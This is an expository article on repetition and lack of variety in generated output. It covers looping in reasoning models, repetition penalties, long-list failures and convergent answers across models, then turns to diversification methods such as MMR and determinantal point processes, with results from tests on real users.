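Adding one atom raises novelty from 0 to 1 and leaves the other scores almost unchanged. In the last column, which compares the generated molecules as a group with known ones, AddCarbon beat every other generator except the LSTM and the sampler. Such a measure can't detect near-copies, because they resemble the originals. Renz and colleagues blame a "rather permissive" novelty metric. The Vendi Score wouldn't help much either, since variants of many different molecules differ from one another. Measuring each generated molecule's distance to the nearest known one would reveal the near-copies.

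In *Genetic algorithms are strong baselines for molecule generation*, Tripp and Hernández-Lobato (2023) repeated the experiment with another collection of molecules. AddCarbon's output was 100 percent valid, 99.94 percent novel and 99.86 percent unique. Ten published machine learning methods scored similarly, nearly all above 94 percent on every measure, so the scores barely distinguished them from a program that adds an atom. Tripp and Hernández-Lobato suggest that the newer methods may also produce variants of known molecules, but less directly. *Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models* (2026) still reports uniqueness and novelty but treats them mainly as checks against copying and duplication.

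Making small changes to a good molecule is a sensible way to look for a better one, because similar molecules often have similar effects. Tripp and Hernández-Lobato tested a program that repeatedly alters and combines molecules and keeps the best. Across 23 tasks, each with a score for some desired property, its total was higher than that of any method in an earlier comparison, though they suspect the lead is partly due to poor tuning of the earlier methods. AddCarbon, by contrast, has no way of telling which of its variants are useful.

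Adding a quality score, as utility*ₖ* does, therefore solves one problem, but a program can exploit that score too. In a second experiment, Renz and colleagues used a trained classifier to guide three programs in a search for molecules that would act on a particular protein. They also scored the molecules with two control classifiers that were not used in the search. One was trained on the same data from a different random start, and the other on separate data. For all three proteins tested, the guiding score rose faster than both control scores, and the score from the control trained on separate data sometimes fell. Many of the top-scoring molecules contained unstable or impractical structures. Anyone who selects items with a quality score should therefore check the final list with a second scorer that was not used to choose them.

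## Finding out why a language model repeats itself

A low distinctness score shows that a list has repeats but not what caused them. Suppose a baker asks for 200 names and only 120 of them are different. The model may have written 120 different names and then repeated one of them on the last 80 lines. It may have produced new names for the first hundred lines and then repeated old ones more and more often. Or a program may have asked for one name in each of 200 separate calls, and the model's most likely names recurred from the start. The count is the same in all three cases, but a fix for one may not help another, or may make it worse.

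| Failure | Symptom | Main cause | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word loop | One passage recurs back to back, often until the output reaches its length limit | Each repetition makes the next one more probable | Search for a long string that occurs many times |
| Lost list | Old items return among new ones, more often as the list grows | The model fails to compare each new item with all the earlier ones | Plot the repeats by their position in the list |
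| Same answers across calls | Each answer looks fine alone, but the answers match one another | Training has concentrated the model's probabilities on a few answers | Compare the answers from many separate calls |

A language model that runs out of valid answers repeats old ones, much as it would if it had lost track of what it already listed. It makes sense to rule out a shortage first by checking that 200 good answers exist.

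### Word loops

Researchers have known about loops since the early days of language models. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) recounts the history. In 2020 Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem by showing that models wrote bland, repetitive text at low temperatures and under beam search, which looks for the most probable passage as a whole instead of drawing one token at a time. Welleck and colleagues responded the same year with unlikelihood training, which teaches a model to give repeated continuations a lower probability. Later research linked models' repetition to repetition in their training text. Loops became less severe as models grew and developers improved the example conversations used in post-training.

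Severe loops came back with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. This reasoning often returns to earlier steps for good reasons, such as checking a result, so the models learn from text that already contains small loops.

Pipis and colleagues gave open reasoning models problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 words or tokens at least 20 times. At low temperature, 76 percent of responses from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped, compared with 37 percent from one with 32 billion. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained to imitate the output of the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30 percent of its responses, while QwQ-32B looped in 4 percent. A model that imitated QwQ-32B perfectly would loop just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of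 the looping to errors in learning.

A language model can get stuck in a loop when it can't distinguish the correct step from other plausible ones. Suppose a student model is trained to imitate a teacher's proofs. At points of a certain kind, the teacher takes the correct next step 70 percent of the time and goes back to restate a known fact 30 percent of the time. If the student can't distinguish the correct step from four others, it does best in training by dividing the 70 percent equally among the five, which gives each 14 percent. Restating the fact is now the most likely move. At a temperature near zero, the student chooses it every time, so the proof never advances.

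Small, consistent errors can also cause loops. When several next steps are about equally good, the student may slightly favor the same one each time a similar situation comes up. In one response, OpenThinker3-1.5B made the same mistake about divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction and started over, several times in a row. Once a passage has recurred, the repetition also raises the probability the model assigns to it recurring again.

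Raising the temperature largely removed the loops, because the software then sometimes picks a less likely step. But the small models still wrote much longer responses than their teacher, because they gave the correct step too little probability. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a harder test, LoopBench, from 700 tasks that tend to set off loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Open reasoning models looped on 15 to 62 percent of them. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two commercial models from 2025, looped on about 5 percent with reasoning switched on, and on none of the 2025 AIME problems. Most of the commercial models' loops were strings of digits. Loops of whole sentences were rare except in open reasoning models.

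Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict the AIME results. But among Qwen models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, the looping rate fell from 62 percent at 7 billion parameters to 56 percent at 14 billion and 50 percent at 32 billion. Among Qwen3 models of similar sizes, it stayed close to 30 percent. Size may reduce looping with some training methods but not others.

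The same experiments show that searching for exact repeats detects a loop late. Duan and colleagues grouped a model's sentences by the model's internal activity as it wrote them. The model began to cycle through the same few groups, making the same points in new words, before any sentence recurred exactly. "But" and "Wait" were unusually frequent just before the exact repetition began.

An exact search can also raise false alarms over legitimate repetition, such as a song's chorus or the repeating digits 142857 in the decimal form of 1/7. *LZ Penalty* (2025) describes a check that combines a search for strings occurring at least 20 times with a second language model that reads the text. This model is instructed to ignore text that is merely repetitive and report only what looks like a malfunction.

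Models also loop outside mathematics. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) reports how often 13 models looped when writing about four topics. Rates varied widely between models, and Mistral's was about 12 to 14 percent for health misinformation in both the 2024 and the 2026 data. GPT-5.4-Mini reached the limit of 2,048 tokens in about 16 percent of its texts on that topic, but this doesn't prove that it looped, since a model may just have a lot to write.

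### Why penalties also remove good repeats

Many programs that run language models offer a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. The most common version divides positive scores by the penalty and multiplies negative scores by it. The penalty applies to tokens, so it can't distinguish a loop from a repeat that the text needs.

In *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, Hollows (2026) measured how repetition penalties damage JSON, a data format in which braces, commas and quotation marks have to recur. A coding model wrote JSON for 200 real-world specifications. Without a penalty, 97 percent of the results were valid, compared with 95.5 percent at a penalty of 1.1 and 23 percent at 1.3.

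The drop is sudden because a slightly larger penalty can change which token the model picks. Suppose the correct next token is a closing brace with a score of 20, and the best alternative is an unused token with a score of 17. A penalty of 1.1 lowers the brace's score to 18.2, so the model still picks it. A penalty of 1.3 lowers it to 15.4, so the model picks the alternative and breaks the file.

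The same penalty setting also has different effects on different models. Adding 5 to all of a model's scores doesn't change its probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter. But it can turn negative scores positive, and the penalty treats negative and positive scores differently. Hollows ran five models with 5 added to every score and again with 5 subtracted. At a penalty of 1.3, between 58 and 96 percent of the tokens differed between the two runs, partly because texts rarely match again after they diverge. Applying the penalty to the logarithms of the probabilities removed the dependence on the added constant and restored valid JSON to 97 percent, but it suppressed repetition less at the same setting.

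A list of bakery names has to repeat some tokens, such as line breaks and perhaps the word "Bakery". A repetition penalty strong enough to prevent a second Golden Crust also discourages Golden Loaf, and it may favor Golden Krust, whose spelling uses tokens that haven't appeared yet. If a user asks for fifty copies of a label or 200 survey answers, the penalty discourages repeats that the request calls for.

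A penalty can target only the bad repeats if a program can recognize them. *Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation* (2025) addresses generated code that repeats a structure with different details, such as a series of "if" statements that each contain a new number. Its method uses the programming language's grammar to find these runs and lowers the probability of only the tokens that continue them. Bakery names have no grammar that a program could use to identify bad repeats.

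### Lists that lose track of themselves

A model can write fluent, varied text and still repeat an item from a hundred lines earlier. In *Attention Overflow*, Sileo (2024) tested this by giving six models a shuffled list with one element missing and asking for the missing one. The lists started at 16 items and doubled in length. Some lists contained numbers and had only one right answer. Others contained films that one person had watched, so many answers were acceptable, but any film already in the list was wrong.

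The leading models of mid-2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, began to suggest items already on the list when it reached around 100 items. Beyond 256 items, the repetition rate rose steeply for every model. Sileo saw the same fault in lists that a model writes itself. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeated many titles in a list of 200 films released in 2022.

Sileo's proposed explanation concerns attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. To suggest something new, the model has to compare a possible answer with every listed item before writing that answer. Sileo speculates that the model has too few processing steps to do this for a long list, but did not examine the model's internal activity.

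A second experiment fits this explanation. Sileo asked Llama 3 8B whether a given item was in the list. For lists of fewer than 1,024 numbers, the model was right about 75 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Sileo judges this much better than its performance when it had to come up with an unlisted item. *AbsenceBench* (2025), which tests whether models can tell what is missing from a text, offers some further support. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised the scores of three models, perhaps because attention could then locate the placeholder. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing.

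Sileo gave Llama 3 8B extra training on lists of fewer than 256 numbers. The model then did better on similar lists, but not on longer lists or lists of other kinds of items.

A model can also repeat itself simply because the early items are no longer in the text it receives. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) describes this problem with an early version of GPT-4 that could process about 8,000 tokens, enough for roughly 80 product ideas. Beyond that point, the first ideas dropped out and later ones could repeat them. The researchers had the model summarize its earlier ideas and included the summaries in the next prompt. Sileo's lists for Llama 3 all fit within the model's limit, so missing text can't explain those repeats.

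A developer can tell the two causes apart by counting tokens to see whether everything fits in the context window. If it does, the developer can ask for one new item with 20 earlier items in the prompt, and then with 200. If the model repeats items only when given the longer list, the problem is length. If it repeats items even from the short list, something other than length is the cause.

### Four thousand ideas, about 200 of them different

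In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas on each of several topics in language-model research. Each prompt contained the titles of all the earlier ideas and asked the model not to repeat them. Si and colleagues converted the ideas into embeddings and treated two as duplicates if their similarity reached 0.8, a threshold they chose after inspecting examples. Removing duplicates left about 5 percent of the ideas, or 200 of every 4,000.

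That count depends heavily on the threshold. False matches add up, as they do in NoveltyBench. If two truly different ideas had a 1 percent chance of scoring above 0.8, independently for each pair, a new idea compared with 200 others would have an 87 percent chance of at least one false match. The ideas were probably very repetitive, but 200 may understate the number of different ideas.

It also isn't clear that the model lost track of its list. It had only the titles of earlier ideas, and two ideas with different titles can propose the same method. It may also have had few ideas to begin with. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) supports this possibility. The researchers reconstructed the earlier work behind real papers, asked models for an idea based on it, and compared the models' ideas with those in the papers. The models' ideas fell into a substantially narrower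 range of types than the human ones. Each request started from its own set of earlier work, so a long list of previous ideas can't have caused the narrower range.

### Long lists from a document, and newer models

When a list's correct items are known, omissions are visible as well. Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, asked models to list every component of a certain kind, such as every sensor, in systems described in patents. The answer to one request contained 65.6 percent of the correct items on average. Combining the answers to four requests, each asking for the full list in different words, raised this to 92.1 percent.

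Chen and Fleming argue that a model writing a list freely has no way to determine when the list is complete, so it both omits and repeats items. Their recall figures measure only the omissions. Combining answers also creates repeats, since two answers may use different names for the same sensor. Their method includes a step that merges such names.

One request missed 34.4 percent of the items. If four requests had each missed items independently at that rate, together they would have missed only 0.344⁴, or 1.4 percent. They actually missed 7.9 percent, so some items must be hard to find whatever the wording, and repeated requests tend to miss the same ones.

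Sileo's models are now more than two years old, so the 100-item figure is a poor guide to current ones. The evidence on newer models is indirect, but it suggests that length still causes problems. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) asks models for random numbers and limits each list to 35, because models consistently skipped numbers or stopped early when asked for more. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measures how much seven reasoning models copy from the prompt in their reasoning. For Qwen-3.5-Plus, the share of three-word sequences in the reasoning that also occurred in the prompt rose from 41.5 percent with a prompt of about 8,000 tokens to 70.8 percent with one of about 64,000. For Claude, the least affected model, it rose from 20.0 to 29.7 percent.

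Neither result shows at what length a current model would start repeating film titles, because copying a fact into the working can be useful and stopping early is a different error from repeating. Before relying on a model for long lists, it helps to test it with a few requests for 200 or 500 items and count the repeats in each block of 50.

### The same answers from separate calls

When each answer comes from a new call, the model has no earlier answers in its context, so repeats show how concentrated its probabilities are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models, 50 times each at a temperature of 1. For 79 percent of the pairs of model and request, the average similarity between the answers' embeddings exceeded 0.8.

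Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of Qwen both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Answers varied only slightly more when a request allowed more of them. For requests with many possible answers, the average similarity across 42 models was 0.800, compared with 0.837 for the rest. Three people had judged each request, and it counted as highly open-ended if any of them thought it had more than 20 reasonable answers. They often disagreed, with one person seeing fewer than three answers where another saw more than 20. The two groups of requests may therefore have differed less in openness than their labels suggest, which would also reduce the gap in similarity.

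Rewording a request also made the answers only slightly less similar. The average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to a request and its paraphrases. In NoveltyBench, paraphrasing also produced only slightly more distinct answers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues had used the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point, though they noted that it wasn't a matched baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score higher even when their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32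 percent of the pairs exceeded 0.8.

Some of the measured similarity therefore comes from the responses answering the same question. But under one of the original study's settings, 61.2 percent of pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so the shared question doesn't explain all of the similarity.

The two papers also disagree about an example. Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time and described two main groups of answers, one calling time a river and the other calling it a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues reread 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models and found a river in 90.2 percent and weaving in only 3.3 percent. The description of two main groups was therefore wrong, but the answers were even more concentrated than it implied. In a new sample from 15 models, 80.5 percent mentioned a river. "Time" also produced some of the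 least varied answers among the 12 topics they tried.

People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may reflect human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect metaphors from people to compare with the models' metaphors, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### One-word answers and human answers

One-word answers avoid arguments about how similar two answers are, because a program can compare them exactly. In *The One-Word Census*, published in October 2026, Parikh gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each. The responses were far more uniform than the number of valid answers would suggest.

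| Request | Most common answer | Share of all models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| A tree | Oak | 95% |
| A tool | Hammer | 95% |
| A flower | Rose | 92% |
| Any word | Serendipity | 46% |
| A virtue | Honesty | 23% |

In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 percent of the total. Models that gave a different answer tended to give the same one. For example, 91 percent of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard. Word frequency explains little of this repetition. If the models had chosen among their own answers in proportion to how often each appears in ordinary text, the most common answer would have had an average share of 12 percent, rather than the actual 63 percent.

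Parikh also compared the models with people, using a survey from around 2004 in which American students listed members of various categories. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of 20 categories. Only 31 percent of the students named oak first when listing trees. Countries were one exception, because 66 percent of the students named the United States, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others. The comparison is rough, since the survey is old and covered students from only one country, but it suggests that the models exaggerate common human choices, at least for these categories.

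A model can give a different answer from other models and still repeat itself. When asked for a cheese, most models named cheddar, but Claude Fable 5 named gouda in all eight calls. Someone who wants eight different cheeses gets no more variety from Fable than from a model that always names cheddar. A developer needs to call one model repeatedly to see whether it repeats itself, and call several models once each to see whether they give the same answer.

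Changing the temperature is not always a reliable check. When Parikh set it to 0, which should make a model's answers nearly identical, 47 of the 105 services returned answers as varied as before. These included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. If a developer raises the temperature on such a service and sees no improvement, the service may have ignored the setting.

### Where in training the variety goes

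Commercial developers rarely publish the intermediate versions of their models, but some open projects release one after each stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used these releases to study Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They collected 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions of the model, on 15 tasks ranging from arithmetic to stories.

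By the Vendi Score, the base model's 16 answers were as varied as about 3.4 completely different ones. After post-training, the score fell to about 1.8. The next table shows how much variety was lost at each training stage, measured by the average difference in meaning between answers. The imitation stage is called supervised fine-tuning. In the preference stage, between imitation and reinforcement learning, the model learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other.

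| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitation | Preferences | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

*Changes are percentages of the base model's variety.*

The first two versions went through the same kinds of training but lost their variety at different points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Think imitated the output of only two other models, while Instruct's examples came from more sources. Instruct began its imitation stage from the Think version and regained some of the lost variety. The two versions also differed in ways other than their data, and all the results come from one family of small models, so the cause remains uncertain.

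Parikh also found the largest change at the imitation stage. The base version of a larger Olmo model gave the most common answer among the 105 models 23 percent of the time. This rose to 54 percent after imitation training, and the later stages raised it only to 57 or 58 percent. The model never answered "serendipity" before imitation training, but did so 14 percent of the time afterward.

Imitation may strengthen preferences that the base model already has. Parikh compared the probabilities that base models gave to the few most popular answers in each category. The models ranked the overall favorite first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, while chance would give 17 percent.

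These results reduce how much of the repetition can be blamed on rewards that score one answer at a time, or on typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. In Olmo, much of the narrowing happened before either could have a direct effect, and reinforcement learning alone left most of the variety in place.

The two studies found different effects from turning off reasoning. When Karouzos and colleagues forced the Think versions to skip their reasoning, the answers became less accurate on hard tasks but no more varied. Parikh found that 22 of 25 commercial and open models gave more conventional answers with reasoning on. Unlike Olmo's Think version, those models were built to work in either mode, and Parikh measured how much they agreed with other models instead of how varied each model's own answers were. Turning reasoning off is therefore worth testing for short,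 open requests, but it may not help.

Losing variety isn't always harmful. A base model gives varied answers to an arithmetic problem partly because many of them are wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83 percent of the loss remained for instructions with checkable requirements, such as a required format, but 38 percent remained for short programming tasks.

In story writing, the Think version used a much wider range of wording than the base model, raising one measure from 0.23 to 0.80, but the average difference in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting different words would have missed this repetition. A language model acting as judge preferred the Think version's stories more than 97 percent of the time, and someone reading a single story would see the improvement but not the repetition.

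### Valid bug reports that everyone sends

This sameness caused problems for the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, in May 2026, when people using the same AI tools reported the same bugs to them. Each report was valid, and the bug may have been new to the person who found it, but the developers already knew about it from someone else's report.

Repetition can waste a lot of effort. Suppose a program has 50 bugs, and 20 people each use a tool to find five. If the tool found a random five each time, the 100 reports would cover about 44 of the bugs. If it always found the same five, the developers would read 95 duplicate reports.

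None of the 20 people could see the problem in their own results, because every list would contain five distinct bugs. The tool or its user would need a record of what others had already reported, but developers often keep reports of security flaws private until they have fixed them.

The duplicates do carry some information. If 20 people find a bug with a common tool, an attacker could find it with that tool too, so it may deserve an earlier fix. A system that merges such reports should therefore record how many it received.

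## Choosing a varied set from many candidates

When a model keeps producing the same few items, one remedy is to collect more candidates than the user needs and choose a set in which each item adds something the others lack. Search engines and recommender systems have done this for decades because their candidates also include near-copies.

A simple search engine scores each document for relevance and lists the documents from highest to lowest. Two nearly identical documents get nearly identical scores, so if one reaches the top of the page, the other does too. A news search can return ten versions of one agency report before the first article that adds anything. This can happen even if every score is accurate, because the engine scores each document without considering what else is on the page.

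The same thing happens with products. *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification* (Ziegler, McNee and colleagues, 2005) describes Amazon customers who had bought many books by Hermann Hesse and whose top five recommendations could all be by Hesse. One of the researchers got recommendations only for books by Robert Heinlein, and another complained of getting only Tolkien.

### Maximal marginal relevance

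Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed choosing the items one at a time and lowering a candidate's score if it resembles something already chosen. They called the method maximal marginal relevance, or MMR. At each step, the program adds the candidate *i* with the highest value of

λ × relevance(*i*) − (1 − λ) × (the highest similarity between *i* and any item already chosen).

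The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the trade-off between relevance and dissimilarity. At λ = 1 the result is the ordinary ranking by relevance, and at λ = 0 only dissimilarity counts.

Suppose a system has three films to recommend: a thriller with a relevance of 0.9, the director's cut of the same thriller with 0.85, and a comedy with 0.6. The two versions of the thriller have a similarity of 0.95, and the comedy has a similarity of 0.1 with each of them. The original thriller comes first at both settings below, because the system hasn't chosen anything yet and that film has the highest relevance. The table compares the other two films for second place.

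| Candidate | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Director's cut | 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.67 | 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.31 |
| Comedy | 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.53 | 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.39 |

The viewer gets the same thriller twice when λ is 0.9, and a thriller and a comedy when λ is 0.7. The choice changes at a λ of about 0.77.

MMR doesn't guarantee distinct items. If the pool contained an exact copy of the thriller under another catalog number, the copy would score 0.71 at λ = 0.9 and also beat the comedy. To avoid repeats entirely, one can first remove duplicates, using whatever definition of a duplicate suits the request, and then use MMR to choose a varied set from the remaining items.

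Carbonell and Goldstein expect different searchers to need different settings. They advise searchers to start with a λ of about 0.3 to survey a subject, then reword the query and raise λ to about 0.7 to concentrate on the most important part. They consider plain relevance ranking very appropriate when there are few relevant documents or the searcher needs to find nearly all of them.

### Determinantal point processes

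MMR penalizes each candidate only for its similarity to the chosen item it most resembles. Suppose a list already has a pure romance and a pure comedy, and the next candidates are a romantic comedy and a romantic thriller, each an even mix of its two genres. Both resemble the romance equally, so they get the same penalty, even though the romantic comedy also overlaps with the comedy.

A determinantal point process, or DPP, scores the whole set at once. *MAP Inference for Customized Determinantal Point Processes* (2020) traces the idea to quantum physics, where it described particles that repel each other. For a set of films, one fills in a table with a row and a column for each film. The entry for films *i* and *j* is *q*ᵢ × *q*ⱼ × *s*ᵢⱼ, where *q* is a film's quality (here, its relevance to the viewer) and *s* is the similarity of the two films, which is 1 for a film compared with itself.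 The set's score is the determinant of this table, a single number computed from all its entries. For two films it is

*q*₁² × *q*₂² × (1 − *s*²).

High quality raises the score and similarity lowers it. The three films from the MMR example give three possible pairs.

| Pair | Score | Chance of being drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Thriller and director's cut | 0.81 × 0.7225 × 0.0975 = 0.057 | 9% |
| Thriller and comedy | 0.81 × 0.36 × 0.99 = 0.289 | 48% |
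| Director's cut and comedy | 0.7225 × 0.36 × 0.99 = 0.257 | 43% |

Geometrically, each film is an arrow whose direction represents its content and whose length represents its quality. The determinant for two films is the square of the area of the parallelogram their arrows form, and for larger sets it is the square of a volume. If two films have similar content, their arrows point almost the same way, so the area is small even if both films are good.

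A DPP gives a score of zero to any set that contains an exact copy, so it rules out duplicates, which MMR only discourages. Adding the romantic comedy to a set that already has the romance and the comedy also makes the score zero, because an even mix of two directions adds no volume. Adding the romantic thriller instead does add some volume. Many viewers would think zero too harsh for the romantic comedy, since it can offer something that neither a romance nor a comedy does.

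This basic version has no λ. The two thrillers would beat the thriller and the comedy if the thrillers' similarity to each other were below about 0.71. Changing that threshold requires changing how the system calculates quality or similarity.

Strictly speaking, a DPP is a way of drawing sets at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores, as in the last column of the table. A system can draw a set this way, which gives the user a different selection on each visit, or look for the set with the highest score. Checking every set is impractical for large pools, since there are roughly 10⁹⁷ ways to choose 60 items from 1,000. *Near-Optimal MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Processes* describes finding the best set as NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case.

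### Diminishing returns and the greedy shortcut

Most systems therefore choose greedily. They take the item that raises the score most, then the item that adds most to the first, and continue until the list is full. This works well for scores with diminishing returns, a property that mathematicians call submodularity. A score *f* is submodular if an item never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set within it:

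*f*(*A* with *x*) − *f*(*A*) ≥ *f*(*B* with *x*) − *f*(*B*), whenever *B* contains everything in *A*.

The number of bugs that a set of tests finds is an example. A test run after fifty others can't find more new bugs than it would have found after only ten of those fifty.

Suppose a programmer has time for two of three tests. One finds bugs 1 to 4, another finds bugs 5 to 8, and a third finds bugs 3 to 7. The greedy method starts with the third test, because it finds five bugs, and then adds the test that finds bugs 1 to 4, for a total of seven. The best pair is the first two tests, which together find all eight.

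In 1978 George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved that a greedily chosen set scores at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 percent, as much as the best set of the same size. This guarantee holds if the score is submodular, starts at zero for an empty set and never falls when an item is added.

Suppose the best set has *k* items and scores 100. Adding all *k* to the greedy method's choices so far would bring the score to at least 100. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of those items must close at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap to 100 alone, and the greedy method always takes an item at least that good. After *k* steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ of its original size, which is always less than 1/*e*, or about 37 percent. For two tests, the guarantee is 75 percent of the best score, and the greedy pair in the example reached 88 percent.

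The guarantee doesn't cover every method that chooses greedily. The logarithm of a DPP's score is submodular, but the score can fall as the set grows. The thriller alone scores 0.81, and adding the comedy lowers this to 0.289. The guarantee therefore applies only to DPPs whose scores never fall when an item is added. MMR's penalty can also make an item's contribution negative. Greedy selection still often works well for both, and for the three films it finds the best pair. Even where the guarantee holds, it applies only to the score, and how well the score reflects the user's satisfaction depends on how well it was designed.

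### Tests with real users

Carbonell and Goldstein had five undergraduates search with both MMR and an ordinary ranking, without telling them how either ordered the documents. Four of the five chose MMR for a final search. They preferred it for finding their way around a subject, and the ordinary ranking for looking at related documents once they had found the right area. Five people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the preference changed with the task, as one would expect if the value of variety depends on what the user is doing.

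Ziegler and colleagues ran a much larger test with 2,125 members of BookCrossing, a website for exchanging books. Each person saw one list of ten recommended books and rated each book, then the list as a whole. The lists came from two kinds of recommender. An item-based recommender suggests books similar to those a reader liked, where books count as similar if the same people tend to like them. A user-based recommender suggests books that readers with similar tastes liked.

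To vary a list, the researchers started with the recommender's top 50 books and kept the top book in first place. For each later place, they ranked the remaining books by how much they differed from those already chosen, and combined this ranking with the original one. They tested two recommenders, giving difference a weight of 0, 30, 40, 50, 70 or 90 percent, for a total of twelve kinds of list.

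With the item-based recommender, satisfaction with the whole list was highest at a weight of 40 percent. At 90 percent it was lower than with no added variety. The evidence for this rise and fall was fairly weak, statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. With the user-based recommender, added variety made no measurable difference to satisfaction, perhaps because its lists were already more varied.

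In both groups, the average rating of the individual books tended to fall as variety increased. Readers of the item-based lists liked a moderately varied list better even though they rated its individual books no higher, which is hard to explain if a list is worth only the sum of its items. This improvement also took very little change, since at weights up to 40 percent, no more than three of the ten books differed on average from the original list.

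Large companies later tested such methods on live traffic. Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, reported substantial short- and long-term increases in engagement after using a DPP on YouTube's homepage. *CAViaR* (2023) describes a video recommender that estimates how much a lack of variety reduces a user's interest in each item. In a live test, engagement rose by 1.7 percent and daily users by 1.5 percent. Amazon's *Customer long term propensity driven Prime Video page composition* reports a 4.6 percent gain from a system that uses a form of MMR to keep neighboring rows from offering the same type of content. That system also changed how it estimated customers' interests, so the gain can't be attributed to MMR alone.

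A French test had a very different result. The pass Culture is a government app that gives young people credit to spend on books, cinema, concerts and other culture, partly to broaden their habits. Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues (2025), in *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes*, tested two DPPs on it for ten days. The app first retrieved 1,000 activities that suited the user. For some users, one of the DPPs then drew 60 of these at random in the way described above. One DPP used a quality score for each activity, and the other set every quality to 1.

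| | No DPP | DPP with quality scores | DPP without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 137,188 | 132,063 | 131,458 |
| Click rate | 0.54% | 0.34% | 0.29% |
| Newness to the user (maximum 6.5) | 3.13 | 3.51 | 3.59 |

Clicks fell by 37 percent with quality scores and by 46 percent without them. The last row measures novelty, though Ibrahim and colleagues call it a diversity metric. An activity earns 2.5 points if its category is new to the user, 2 for a new type of venue, and smaller amounts for a new subcategory, venue or genre. Neither DPP rewarded novelty directly. The quality scores came from a model trained on users' past behavior and estimated only how well an activity would suit someone. Both DPPs spread the activities over many subjects, which probably made unfamiliar ones more likely to appear, and the novelty score rose by 12 and 15 percent.

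Dropping the quality scores reduced clicks by a further 14 percent and raised novelty by only 2 percent, so a system that diversifies should keep the scores. In an earlier simulation with 10,000 mostly active users, relevance fell by only 24 to 27 percent. The simulation measured relevance by how well the activities matched the user's profile, which underestimated the loss of clicks.

Two features of the design may have made the loss larger than necessary. The software described each activity with 64 numbers, and in 64 dimensions any set of more than 64 arrows has a volume of zero, so a set of 60 has to use nearly every available direction, including some that hardly interest the user. The app also sorted its final list by popularity. Without the DPP it could apparently put the most popular of all 1,000 activities first, so some of the lost clicks may be due to the chosen activities being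 less popular rather than more varied.

The BookCrossing lists that readers liked best replaced at most three books in ten, while the French DPP picked 60 activities out of 1,000 almost from scratch. A little variety seems to help when a list is very uniform, but a lot can do more harm than good. Clicks aren't the only relevant measure for a program meant to broaden people's habits, but the novelty score measures what the app showed, not what users booked.

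### Batches that must also differ from earlier ones

When a baker has seen ten names and asks for ten more, the new names have to differ from each other and from the first ten. In *Adaptive Quality-Diversity Trade-offs for Large-Scale Batch Recommendation*, Réda, Rigaux and colleagues (2026) call the first kind of difference local diversity and the second global diversity.

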